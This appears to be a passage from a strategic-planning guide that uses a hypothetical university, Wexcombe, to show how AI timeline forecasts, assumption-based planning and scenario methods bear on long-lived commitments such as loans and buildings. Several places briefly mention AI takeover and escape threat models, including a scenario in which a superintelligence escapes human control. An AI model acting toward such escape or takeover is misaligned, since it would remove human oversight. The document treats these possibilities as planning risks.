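| Vouch for past degrees | The 2090s or later | Another body must take over the register | The records survive | Employers can tell a real record from a forgery |
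| Build and run the teaching building (planned) | The 2080s | Little now, most of the £200 million after construction | Building costs stay near the estimate | Students will still come to a campus to learn |

Several of these commitments depend on tuition. If enrolment halved and fees stayed the same, Wexcombe would lose £150 million a year, nearly twice what the endowment pays out. It could probably still afford the loan on its own, which at 5 percent interest would cost £15 million a year, a tenth of the remaining tuition. But it would also be paying lecturers who had few students, covering any pension shortfall and perhaps heating a half-empty teaching building. The council should also sort the list by assumption, to see which commitments could fail together.

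The cost of leaving a commitment can also rise just when Wexcombe wants to leave. The finance office might expect to sell the student housing if enrolment fell. But if AI tutors drew students away from every university in the country, they would all be selling student housing at once, which would lower the price. Norway's State Reserve Fund had a similar problem with its foreign bonds.

### Finding the assumptions that matter

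*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a systematic way to do this. RAND, a non-profit American research institution, developed the method for the US Army, whose planners had been extrapolating trends up to 30 years ahead. Planners start with an existing plan, list its assumptions, identify those that could fail in the period the plan covers, and choose "signposts", or warning signs, for each. They then look for actions that make failure less likely or less harmful.

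An assumption, in their sense, is an assertion about the future that underlies what an organisation does or plans to do. They deliberately left truth out of the definition because people often mistake confident judgements for facts. An assumption is important if its failure would force large changes to the plan. The Army expected to fight alongside allies but would have fought in much the same way without them, so that assumption was not important. It also took for granted that its long-range weapons would be effective, which was important because its plan would have been in serious trouble if they weren't. Wexcombe may expect AI to mark most essays by 2030, but the council can leave that forecast off the list if Wexcombe would keep the same loan, staff and buildings either way.

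An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the planning horizon, the furthest date the plan considers. Planners have to choose the horizon first, since almost any assumption could fail eventually. The assumption that employers value degrees may be fairly safe until 2030, when most current students will have graduated, but much less safe until 2066, when the loan falls due.

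Unstated assumptions are the hardest to find and often the most useful. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions behind the Army's plan, eight of them unstated, and among the examples they print, only the unstated ones were arguably important. To find such assumptions, they recommend looking at an organisation's choices rather than its claims to quality. Every army wants excellent soldiers, so saying so reveals little about the future it expects, but an army that prefers attack to defence is probably relying on an assumption about its enemies. Similarly, Wexcombe's council can learn nothing from the phrase "world-class teaching", but a decision to build lecture rooms for 18-year-olds shows that the university expects them to keep coming.

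To find out what might change, the RAND team asked 16 experts to imagine that they had slept for 30 years and had to work out what the Army now did. They could ask only ten yes-or-no questions about the world, and 14 of them finished the exercise. Wexcombe could try this with a council member who "wakes" in 2056 and has to guess what the university teaches and who pays for it. She might ask whether most adults still earn wages, or whether an elected government can still overrule the people who run the most powerful AI. Each question points to an assumption in the current plan. Dewar and colleagues thought outsiders might be better at this part, though finding the assumptions in the first place takes people who know the organisation well.

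In *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), Dewar uses a dinner date to explain shaping and hedging actions. If your car is unreliable, repairing it beforehand is a shaping action, because it makes the car more likely to get you there. Asking a neighbour whether you could borrow theirs is a hedging action, because it helps if your car breaks down anyway. A hedge usually leaves you somewhat worse off in the future you expect, but limits your losses if things turn out differently. To find hedges, planners assume a possible failure has happened and ask what they would wish they had done.

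| Wexcombe's assumption | How AI could break it | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers pay more for graduates | AI does junior graduates' work for less | Design courses with employers around work they still want people to do | Develop courses for adults who want to learn for its own sake |
| Students come to a campus to learn | AI tutors teach as well at home for a fraction of the price | Put more of each degree into laboratory work and small groups | Get permission now to let rooms to other users |
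| Research needs this many people | AI runs experiments and writes papers | Ask funders to pay for people who check AI's results | Train some chemists to run automated laboratories |
| Employers trust its records | Forged certificates become impossible to spot by eye | Agree a shared way to verify degrees with other universities | Keep a copy of the register offline |

Shaping actions work only where an institution has some control. Wexcombe can redesign a chemistry degree, but it has almost no influence over how quickly AI learns to do accountants' work, so hedges probably matter more for the first assumption. Few hedges would help in an AI-decisive future, because every commitment on Wexcombe's list depends on people still obeying courts and governments.

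Nobody at Wexcombe is likely to write that assumption down. Dewar counts the belief that life will go on much as before among the "trivial" assumptions most people make. Dewar and colleagues describe suppressed assumptions, which people recognise but leave out of the plan, such as the Army's belief that there would still be a separate army in 15 years. Wexcombe's equivalent is the assumption that it will still exist. Dewar and colleagues suggest reviewing such assumptions occasionally, in private if necessary.

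The evidence that the method works is thin and comes mainly from the people who developed it. Dewar and colleagues accept that no short-term test could prove that it works, and they judge it by whether planners find it useful. Dewar describes a manufacturer whose plans in late 2000 assumed that the economy would keep booming. His team pointed this out and the head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the firm had finished. Dewar says the firm was at least less surprised. He also reports that individual universities and state higher-education boards have used the method, though many of its applications were confidential. The adviser who wrote the practical guide rarely sees the method in British policy circles. The main reasons to use it at Wexcombe are that it is cheap and that the council would otherwise have no list.

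### Lists for other institutions

A pension fund's list would be shorter, because nearly all its promises are to pay money. The fund would need to ask whether members will keep earning wages from which to contribute, and whether AI-assisted medicine could make them live much longer than it expects, which would raise the cost of their pensions.

A church has many duties with no end date and no contract, so if it abandons one, it mainly loses its members' trust. Its most vulnerable assumption may be that people will want spiritual guidance from another person. The Vatican warns in *Antiqua et nova* that some people are already tempted to look for meaning in AI.

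A national library promises to keep what a country publishes, in principle forever. It assumes that people write slowly enough for the library to store the results and that cataloguers can tell who wrote what. AI could undermine both assumptions while people still read.

### What three published statements assume about AI

*Antiqua et nova* describes AI as "a tool, not a person" and AGI as hypothetical. It accepts that people may lose some control over systems that learn independently, and that human labour may lose its economic value as AI grows more powerful. It also says existential risk, the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival, deserves serious attention, but considers deliberate misuse a more immediate concern.

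The note's general advice is that individuals, companies and governments should respond as the effects of AI become clearer. That makes sense if people will still be able to respond, as they could in an AI-mediated future, but the note contains no plan for the Church's own schools, property or staff if people can't. This is unsurprising in a statement of doctrine, but a bishop managing a pension fund would have to work out the practical consequences himself.

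Leo XIV took up the subject sixteen months later in his first encyclical (a formal papal letter), *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), which he signed on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour. He calls for regulation of AI, opposes letting it make lethal decisions in war and discusses its effects on work, but he does not discuss AGI or superintelligence. *What the Pope got wrong*, a critical commentary in the AI publication Transformer, presents the encyclical as soft compared with *Antiqua et nova*. Leo may have left out AGI and superintelligence deliberately, since a letter meant to last for decades could date badly if it relied on a forecast. Readers can't tell from the encyclical whether he thinks transformative AI is unlikely or chose to write about something else.

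Leo's less prominent decision to set up a commission on AI may matter more for planning, because a commission can change its view when the evidence changes. According to *Magnifica Humanitas*, a commentary by a Jesuit priest (Spadaro, 2026), Leo set it up the day after he signed the encyclical. It brings together seven Vatican institutions, which take turns coordinating it.

Forestry England's aim doesn't mention AI either, and it doesn't need to, because a good statement of purpose should hold whatever the technology. Forestry England should instead consider AI in its plans for individual forests, which depend on particular staff, machines and timber buyers.

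### How the list goes wrong

The most damaging mistake is to define the purpose as whatever the institution does now. Dewar and colleagues give the example of Swiss watchmakers, who produced the first digital watch but dismissed it as a curiosity that had little to do with their profession. Japanese firms then took over much of the market. A university that defines itself by its lectures could dismiss AI tutors in the same way. But the Swiss later did well selling expensive mechanical watches, so some customers evidently cared about more than the time. Some students may likewise pay for human teachers even if AI teaches just as well, but Wexcombe would need to find out how many.

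Another mistake is to write assumptions so vaguely that nobody could show them to be false. "AI will transform higher education" is one example, and "graduates will remain in demand" is little better. Wexcombe's average fee is about £16,700, so the council could write instead that at least 15,000 students will enrol in 2035 and pay an average of that much in today's money. That would bring in about £250 million. Anyone could check this assumption in the autumn of 2035.

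For some important assumptions, no single event would clearly show that they had failed. Planners at an Army workshop imagined a future in which the Army no longer kept the peace around the world, and they couldn't find one event that would clearly signal its arrival. The assumption that people can still overrule AI has a similar problem. The council would have to judge it from several signs together, such as whether courts still reverse decisions made by AI and whether governments obey the courts.

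Long lists also tempt planners to delete whatever seems unlikely. Dewar and colleagues point out that planners could easily have crossed out the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe as unlikely, shortly before it happened. They want leaders, or planners with the leaders' explicit authority, to make such cuts. At Wexcombe the council would make them, since the head of chemistry has an obvious reason to delete the line about chemistry students no longer coming.

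## Using uncertain forecasts of when AI will transform society

Most of the assumptions on Wexcombe's list look fairly safe for the next few years and less safe after that, so the council needs some idea of when AI might make them false. An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when AI will reach a stated threshold. People often shorten it to a single year, usually the median, by which the forecaster gives AI an even chance of reaching the threshold.

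Planners need to know a forecast's range as well as its median year. Suppose one forecaster is almost certain that transformative AI will arrive between 2036 and 2040. Another gives it a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2031 and a 10 percent chance of taking more than a century. Both could report a median of 2038. If Wexcombe trusts the first forecaster, it can safely sign an eight-year contract but should worry about any 20-year one. If it trusts the second, even the eight-year contract is risky, though a 40-year one might still turn out fine.

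### Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

The second forecast is a real one from the philosopher Toby Ord, who argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His median is 2038, and his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10 percent chance on either side. He puts the chance of arrival within five years at about 1 in 5.

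Ord uses "transformative AI" to mean, roughly, AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He admits that such thresholds are vague, and compares them to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can't say exactly when they entered the cloud, but they later agree that they are above it, and knowing about the cloud helped them plan the route.

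Ord first argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. In January 2025 Dario Amodei thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both camps have moved their forecasts earlier as evidence came in, so neither is simply being stubborn. Ord says that to hold a narrow forecast, you would have to think it very unlikely that your peers see things more clearly than you do.

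This argument is stronger for Wexcombe's council than for an AI researcher. A researcher who finds a mistake in a rival's model has good reason to give that model less weight, while the council mostly can't tell who has made a mistake. Still, even a wide range of opinions may not include the true date.

Ord also points out that individual forecasters are very unsure. When Ord wrote, even Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast was broad. His most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but his median was 2030 and his 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord divides this forecast into US presidential terms, with a 28 percent chance of arrival in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35 percent in the next term, 13 percent in the one after that, and 24 percent later. A council that planned only for the most likely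 term would ignore 65 percent of Kokotajlo's distribution. Ord thinks "no idea when it will happen" would be a better summary of this forecast than "four years", although it understates how much information the forecast contains.

Ord warns against two common responses to this uncertainty. Officials may pick whichever credible date they prefer, like a mayor who ignores a 20 percent chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because experts also think it might not. Or they may wait for the uncertainty to clear up, which he thinks is unlikely to happen until AI is already changing the world. The AI Futures Project gives another reason not to wait. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow its forecast, the project replied that it should on average, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. If progress looked slower than expected, the remaining probability would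 spread over more years.

Ord advises hedging. People are least prepared for an early arrival, so he wants governments, academics and civil society to put somewhat more effort into preparing for one than its probability alone would justify. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and be betting on an early arrival.

A later arrival would also give the world more time to change. If transformative AI came in 2028, the American president, the leading AI companies and the main technologies would probably be the same as today. By 2035, a financial crash might have put some of those companies out of business, China might lead in chips or have invaded Taiwan, and unemployment might be above 10 percent. Wexcombe could prepare for 2028 by studying today's suppliers and laws in detail, but that work might be useless by 2035. Broader preparations, such as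 training staff to judge unfamiliar systems, would probably stay useful for longer.

Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect. His forecast gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so even if AI made the book worthless, the book would keep 80 percent of its expected value. The same calculation applies to a new chemistry degree that needs five years to produce its first graduates. Ord guesses that if your best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be your best option about half the time after you account for AI. Whether it is depends on how much better it was than the next-best option.

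### What the latest forecasts measure

Other forecasters use different thresholds, some of which matter much more to a university than others. The AI Futures Project mainly forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Wexcombe's students and lenders might notice nothing when one arrived, but the forecasters care because it could speed up the development of more capable AI.

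In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update from the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts slightly earlier. That update uses three methods, based on the length of coding tasks that AI can do, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up their programmers. The three give similar dates, which makes Kokotajlo a little more confident. The methods aren't fully independent, though, since the same people chose the inputs for all three and fed them into the same larger model.

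Readers can check the programmer method by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at AI companies 2 times as fast, and that an Automated Coder would make them about 20 times as fast. He subtracts 1 from each figure, because a speed of 1 means AI gives no help, and assumes the remainder doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

That answer depends heavily on the first estimate. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave a present speed of 4, which would cut the wait to about 13 months. A study by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found a speed-up between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought its method made these figures too low. A starting speed of 1.04, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly a lower bound, would make the wait about 44 months. Forecasters who agree on everything else could therefore differ by two and a half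 years if they disagree about how useful AI is today.

Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thought the full model was overconfident. He lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent, and by January 2035 from nearly 90 to 80 percent. All these forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without government limits or voluntary pauses such as OpenAI's after the break-in at Hugging Face, so Wexcombe should expect somewhat later dates.

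The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of experts, members of the public, and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their forecasts of when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the public by 2037. An AI could reach this level on software tasks and still be very bad at running a chemistry practical.

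Planners should check exactly what a survey asked before relying on its forecasts, as an earlier result from the same panel shows. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23 percent chance that by 2030 AI would be doing years of research in days or weeks and writing novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. A reader objected that this misreported the survey, which had asked what share of the panel would say that such a scenario had come about. An expert who was sure it wouldn't, but who expected a quarter of the panel to say it had, would have answered 25 percent. The institute then reworded its claim.

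AI Impacts, a project that surveys AI researchers, asks them about two thresholds. High-level machine intelligence is reached when machines can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do the work better and more cheaply than human workers. Both thresholds concern what is possible, whether or not employers have adopted it.

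Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the latest survey, reports a median forecast of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The latest median for full automation is 2098, 56 years later. This gap is strange because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The survey's organisers don't know why the gap is so large. Wexcombe's loan ends in 2066, 24 years after the median for high-level machine intelligence and 32 years before the median for full automation.

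AI Impacts published the survey in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024, so the results are also older than they look. About 10 percent of the 19,874 people invited replied, and the organisers think the sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests a way to combine answers about tasks and occupations, and reports that the median expert gives a 20 percent chance of automation by 2048 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. But a quarter of the experts put the chance of automation by 2048 at about 1 percent or less.

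Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045. Under a looser definition, AGI may already have arrived. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3 percent of 103 researchers said that AGI already existed. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The poll is too small to carry much weight, but it shows that "when will AGI arrive?" is a poor question to put to a consultant, because the answer depends on the definition.

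| Forecast | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI could take over if misaligned, and doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 50% by 2038 |
| AI Futures Project (Halstead) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than AI coding | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035, if progress is as fast as feasible |
| Forecasting Research Institute (experts) | AI succeeds 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks | 50% by 2030 |
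| AI Impacts survey | AI can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2098 |
| Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |

Ord's threshold is the closest of these to what Wexcombe needs, because it concerns changes to the world. His forecast is useful for a worked example, but it is one person's judgement, and the council shouldn't mistake it for a consensus.

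### How far to trust the methods

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed these methods for RAND. They found that differing definitions cause much of the apparent disagreement, and they separate three stages that people often confuse: an AI with some capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; companies then put it into widely used products; and later it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. A forecast of AGI by 2030 and a forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

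The gap between these stages is also uncertain. American factories took two to four decades after they first adopted electricity to become much more productive, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Signing up for a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a factory, so ChatGPT's fast growth is weak evidence of how soon AI could replace a university's teaching.

Better definitions wouldn't resolve every disagreement. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still disagree widely about whether larger versions of current systems will be enough for AGI, how fast society will adopt it, and how much AI will speed up AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers expected AI to progress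 from assistant to autonomous developer of AI, but they also disagreed about when this would happen and what would follow.

Nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI, because AGI hasn't arrived under the definitions most forecasters use. Sarma and colleagues cite a discouraging analysis of 95 older AI predictions, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had failed. Forecasters also tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they made the prediction, though the data are limited. There is no evidence on whether AI researchers' knowledge of the technology matters more here than superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

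Short-range forecasts have done better. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in a 2025 exercise were about right on benchmark scores, but expected too little revenue growth and too much public attention to AI. This gives the council some reason to take forecasts about next year seriously, but much less reason to trust forecasts about 2045.

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, also have problems. When researchers released MMLU, a hard test covering 57 subjects, in 2020, the best model scored about 43 percent. By 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent, close to human experts, and the test could no longer distinguish between the leading systems. Models may also score well because they have seen the questions before. When researchers hid one of the answer options in MMLU, GPT-4 guessed it correctly 57 percent of the time. Capabilities also sometimes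 seem to jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that suddenly got much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are.

The people who produce the evidence often have a stake in it. OpenAI paid for a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its own model's score. Forecasting models usually come from one person or a small team, and few outsiders have tried to reproduce their results. Forecasts can also influence what they predict, because an early date attracts money and talent that may bring AI sooner.

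Sarma and colleagues rate three signals as highly robust: growth in the computing power used to train AI, investment by technology companies, and the general shift towards earlier forecasts. They give low ratings to specific dates and forecasts of economic effects. Their ratings measure how consistent and independent a signal is, not how well it predicts a date. The three highly rated signals still overlap, because investment pays for the computing power and forecasters look at both. Wexcombe should probably count them as one and a half pieces of evidence instead of three.

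AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the review's text, which people directed, checked and revised. This is an unusual weakness, because the review's warning about independence concerns those same companies. The researchers say they found no systematic bias, and the review is open about its method. Sarma and colleagues conclude that planners should use forecasts to structure scenarios, and should keep reassessing them, instead of optimising for one date.

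### How much of a 40-year building comes before transformative AI

Suppose the council uses a 40-year period to assess the planned teaching building, about as long as it would take to repay a loan. It wants to know how many of those years are likely to come before transformative AI.

Let T be the number of years until transformative AI arrives. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that it has not arrived by year t:

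S(t) = P(T > t)

Pension actuaries use the same function for the chance that a pensioner is still alive. Here S(0) is 1, since transformative AI hasn't arrived yet, and S can only fall over time.

Ord's forecast gives four more points on the curve: S is 0.9 at 3 years, 0.8 at 5 years, 0.5 at 12 years (his median, counted from 2026) and 0.1 at 100 years. The area under the curve from 0 to 40 is the expected number of the first 40 years that will pass before transformative AI arrives. A year in which S is 0.8 adds 0.8 to the total, because there is an 80 percent chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived.

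To find the area, the council can join the points with straight lines. The last line runs from 0.5 at year 12 to 0.1 at year 100, and passes through about 0.373 at year 40.

| Period | Years | Average S | Expected years before arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–2029 | 3 | 0.95 | 2.85 |
| 2029–2031 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| 2031–2038 | 7 | 0.65 | 4.55 |
| 2038–2066 | 28 | 0.436 | 12.22 |
| Total | 40 | | 21.3 |

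So about 21 of the 40 years should fall before transformative AI. The same is true of Wexcombe's existing loan, which covers the same years. If a building took four years to construct, its 40 years would run from 2030 to 2070, and only about 19 would fall before transformative AI, because the years most likely to come before it would pass during construction.

The straight lines probably make these figures too high. S falls by about 4.3 percentage points a year from 2031 to 2038, then by less than half a point a year on the last line, which runs to 2126. Nothing is likely to cause such a sudden change in 2038, which is just a year for which Ord gave a number. His distribution has a peak followed by a long tail, so the real curve would keep falling quickly for a while after 2038 and then flatten, which puts it below the straight line.

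If S instead fell by the same proportion every year after 2038, about 1.8 percent, and still reached 0.1 at year 100, the total would be 20 years. A curve that fell faster at first could reduce the total to 19 years. The error is much smaller than the effect of choosing another forecaster. With Alexander's forecast, the same method gives 9 to 15 years. The range is wide because he gives no figure after 2045, and his threshold is AGI, not transformation.

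The 21-year average is also a poor guide to when AI will arrive. On the straight lines, there is a 20 percent chance that the building gets less than five years before transformative AI and a 37 percent chance that it gets all 40. The chance that AI arrives between 18 and 24 years from now is only about 3 percent, so if the council designed the building to last exactly 21 years, that lifespan would almost certainly be wrong.

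The building would also still have value after transformative AI arrives. People tend to adopt AI some time after it becomes capable of doing the work. Alexander gives only a 25 percent chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within three years of being able to do 90 percent of them, and a 50 percent chance within ten years. Students might still want to learn together, or Wexcombe might rent the rooms to a hospital. If AI produced many more ideas for experiments, space that Wexcombe could convert into laboratories might even become more valuable.

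If each year after transformative AI arrives were worth half as much as an ordinary year, the 40 years would be worth about 31 ordinary ones (21.3 plus half of 18.7). If those later years were worth nothing, as they might be in an AI-decisive future, the 40 years would be worth about 21. The building could also lose its value before transformative AI arrives, since AI tutors could empty the classrooms without doubling the rate of scientific progress. Discounting would strengthen the case for the building a little, because it gives more weight to the early years, when transformative AI is less likely to have arrived.

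### Whether the numbers give false precision

A council member could reasonably object that Ord's probabilities are one philosopher's judgement, and that other informed people would choose different ones. Multiplying them gives an answer to one decimal place, which makes a guess look like a measurement. The 21-year figure might then be repeated in later board papers after people had forgotten where it came from.

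The usual reply is that a plan relies on such numbers even if the council refuses to estimate them. If Wexcombe borrows for 40 years based on its enrolment trends, it is acting as if S stays close to 1 until 2066, or as if transformative AI would barely affect the building. Few members would defend either assumption if they heard it stated.

This reply is right, but it proves less than it seems to, because a decision to build is consistent with different forecasts. The council might expect AI to come late, or it might expect AI to come early but think students will still want classrooms. So the council can't avoid taking some position on AI, but it doesn't have to adopt Ord's or state its own as a precise probability.

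A better use of the figures is to work out how useful the building must be after transformative AI arrives to justify its cost. Suppose it covers its cost if it provides the equivalent of 25 ordinary years of use. On Ord's forecast, each year of use after transformative AI must be worth at least a fifth of an ordinary year. On Alexander's, it must be worth between about two fifths and a half. Council members who can't agree on a date may still agree that a flexible building would meet both thresholds and that a block of fixed lecture theatres might not.

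## Building a set of AI scenarios

A forecast can give Wexcombe's council a rough probability of transformative AI by 2035, but the council needs scenarios to work out what would happen to the university if it came. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) sets out the usual requirements. A scenario has to be possible, consistent, relevant to the decision, and different enough from the organisation's expectations to challenge them, but it doesn't have to be likely. The scenarios in a set must also differ in structure, so four versions of Wexcombe's enrolment forecast, each slightly more pessimistic than the last, would count as one scenario.

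The method comes from military planning. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote scenarios about how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, since nobody had experienced one between two nuclear powers. He and Wiener later defined a scenario as a hypothetical sequence of events that directs attention to causes and decision points. Pierre Wack and other planners at the oil company Shell made the method famous in business in the early 1970s. Their scenarios ranged from one in which oil-producing states restricted supply to one in which growth continued without a crisis. When the oil embargo came in October 1973, Shell's leaders had already thought through a disruption. But one success is weak evidence of how often the method works, and companies have little reason to publicize scenarios that missed.

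### Two axes and four scenarios

The simplest method uses two uncertainties. A group agrees on the question it wants the scenarios to answer, lists the developments that could affect the answer, and picks two that are both important and hard to predict. It draws them as crossing axes and writes a story for each of the four corners.

The Association of Research Libraries (ARL) and the Coalition for Networked Information (CNI) used this method for *The ARL/CNI 2035 Scenarios* (2024), and more than 300 of their members took part. The two axes were how well people anticipate AI's effects when they design it and how far society adopts AI and adapts to it. In Democratizing AI, careful design and open access help people and AI work closely together. In Technocratic AI, the technology mostly changes consumer products and has little effect on research. In Divisive AI, hasty adoption spreads biased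 and faulty systems. In Autonomous AI, AI becomes an increasingly independent research partner, and people give up more and more control to it, partly without realizing it.

The same character, the director of a research foundation, appears in all four worlds. In one of them, Democratizing AI, she puts in an AI contact lens after waking and spends the morning with people writing rules for brain-computer interfaces. Following one person makes the worlds easier to compare than four lists of trends would be.

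The second axis combines how much AI people use with how well they cope with it. In Divisive AI, people use a lot of AI and cope badly, so the scenario could sit at either end of the axis. Two axes also leave out a great deal. ARL and CNI made up for this by exploring 17 narrower uncertainties within the four worlds, including who holds power over AI.

Libraries have since used the scenarios in their planning. A later ARL toolkit helps leaders assess which of their strategies would succeed or fail in each world, and whether they would be ready for it. Library leaders who met in December 2024 agreed on four urgent priorities, and Stephen's Lighthouse's *ARL and CNI Release Report on Strategic Implications of AI Futures* quotes two of them: training staff now and using collections that commercial AI companies lack. According to Knowledgespeak, the report on that workshop covers what has changed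 since and warns that AI is turning from a tool that researchers use into an agent that acts for them.

### Listing every combination

Morphological analysis can handle more factors. Planners list the factors that could vary, give each a few possible values, write out every combination, remove the inconsistent ones, and group the rest into scenarios.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* with 25 factors and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. These questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team ruled out combinations by looking at pairs and triplets of answers, then grouped the rest into about ten storylines. It spent several months revising the storylines with 20 outside experts, none of whom worked for an AI company. CFG's *The future of AI* presents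 the result as five scenarios with two endings each.

CFG cut its list from 25 factors to nine by removing those that were mainly causes of the others, such as a public backlash, and those that were mainly results, such as job losses. This makes sense for a team studying AI policy, but job losses matter more to a university than almost anything else on the list. Wexcombe could borrow CFG's factors, but it would have to work out the effect on jobs in each scenario.

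Ruling out combinations requires more judgement than it seems. CFG ruled out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI could greatly speed up AI research. That is a prediction about how governments will behave, and it could be wrong. CFG also assumed that no developer could be a year ahead of all its competitors while America's lead over China was less than a year, unless countries had agreed to coordinate. But America's lead is also less than a year if China is ahead. Read literally, the rule excludes futures in which a Chinese company is far ahead, which may be unlikely but aren't contradictory.

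CFG also left out, for a different reason, futures in which anyone can download powerful AI and nobody misuses it on a large scale. It omitted them because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because the harmless futures are unlikely. Counting CFG's endings to judge the risk would therefore make freely available AI look more dangerous than CFG's own reasoning supports.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, used only three factors. They prepared the exercise for a workshop in Ottawa in March 2025, which the Centre for International Governance Innovation ran with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office for about 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives. Five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers make 30 combinations for 2030. They kept five:

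- AI stalls near its present level.
- AI is advanced and widespread but remains below AGI.
- Two or more groups each control a superintelligence.
- One group controls the only superintelligence.
- A superintelligence escapes human control.

They think it highly unlikely that people could control a superintelligence, at least if one arrives soon, yet two of their five scenarios assume that people can. They kept these scenarios because some companies and policymakers are counting on such control. Wexcombe could likewise write a scenario for any future its plans depend on, even one that most of the council doubts.

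### Working back from a desired future

In backcasting, planners describe a future that people want, ask what would have to be true shortly before it, and repeat the question until they reach something they could do this year.

The closest well-known example for AI comes from the AI Futures Project. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, told one story of rapid progress with two endings. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes the endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power, and says that millions of people, including the US vice president, read the scenario. The project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

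Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains the plan's timeline. The two countries move their AI chips to data centres that both can inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Treaties also tend to collapse, and better technology would eventually let people train dangerous AI on a few hidden computers. The countries therefore have to finish the safety work within a decade or two. Someone who started from the present and asked only how to slow AI down might miss that deadline.

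The plan has an obvious limit, because it assumes that the American government makes only good choices, although the story is more credible because other countries act in their own interests. Only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by the mid-2030s. Even in this hopeful future, the wages that Wexcombe's students expect to earn would mostly have disappeared with 30 years left on the loan.

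The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* describes two other hopeful futures. One relies on powerful AI tools with little ability to act on their own, and the other on decentralised technology that strongly emphasises defence. The institute based these scenarios on expert interviews and several rounds of feedback, and posted questions about their milestones on Metaculus, a forecasting site. Posting such questions is a good habit for backcasters, since people who have just written about a future they want are poor judges of whether its first steps will happen.

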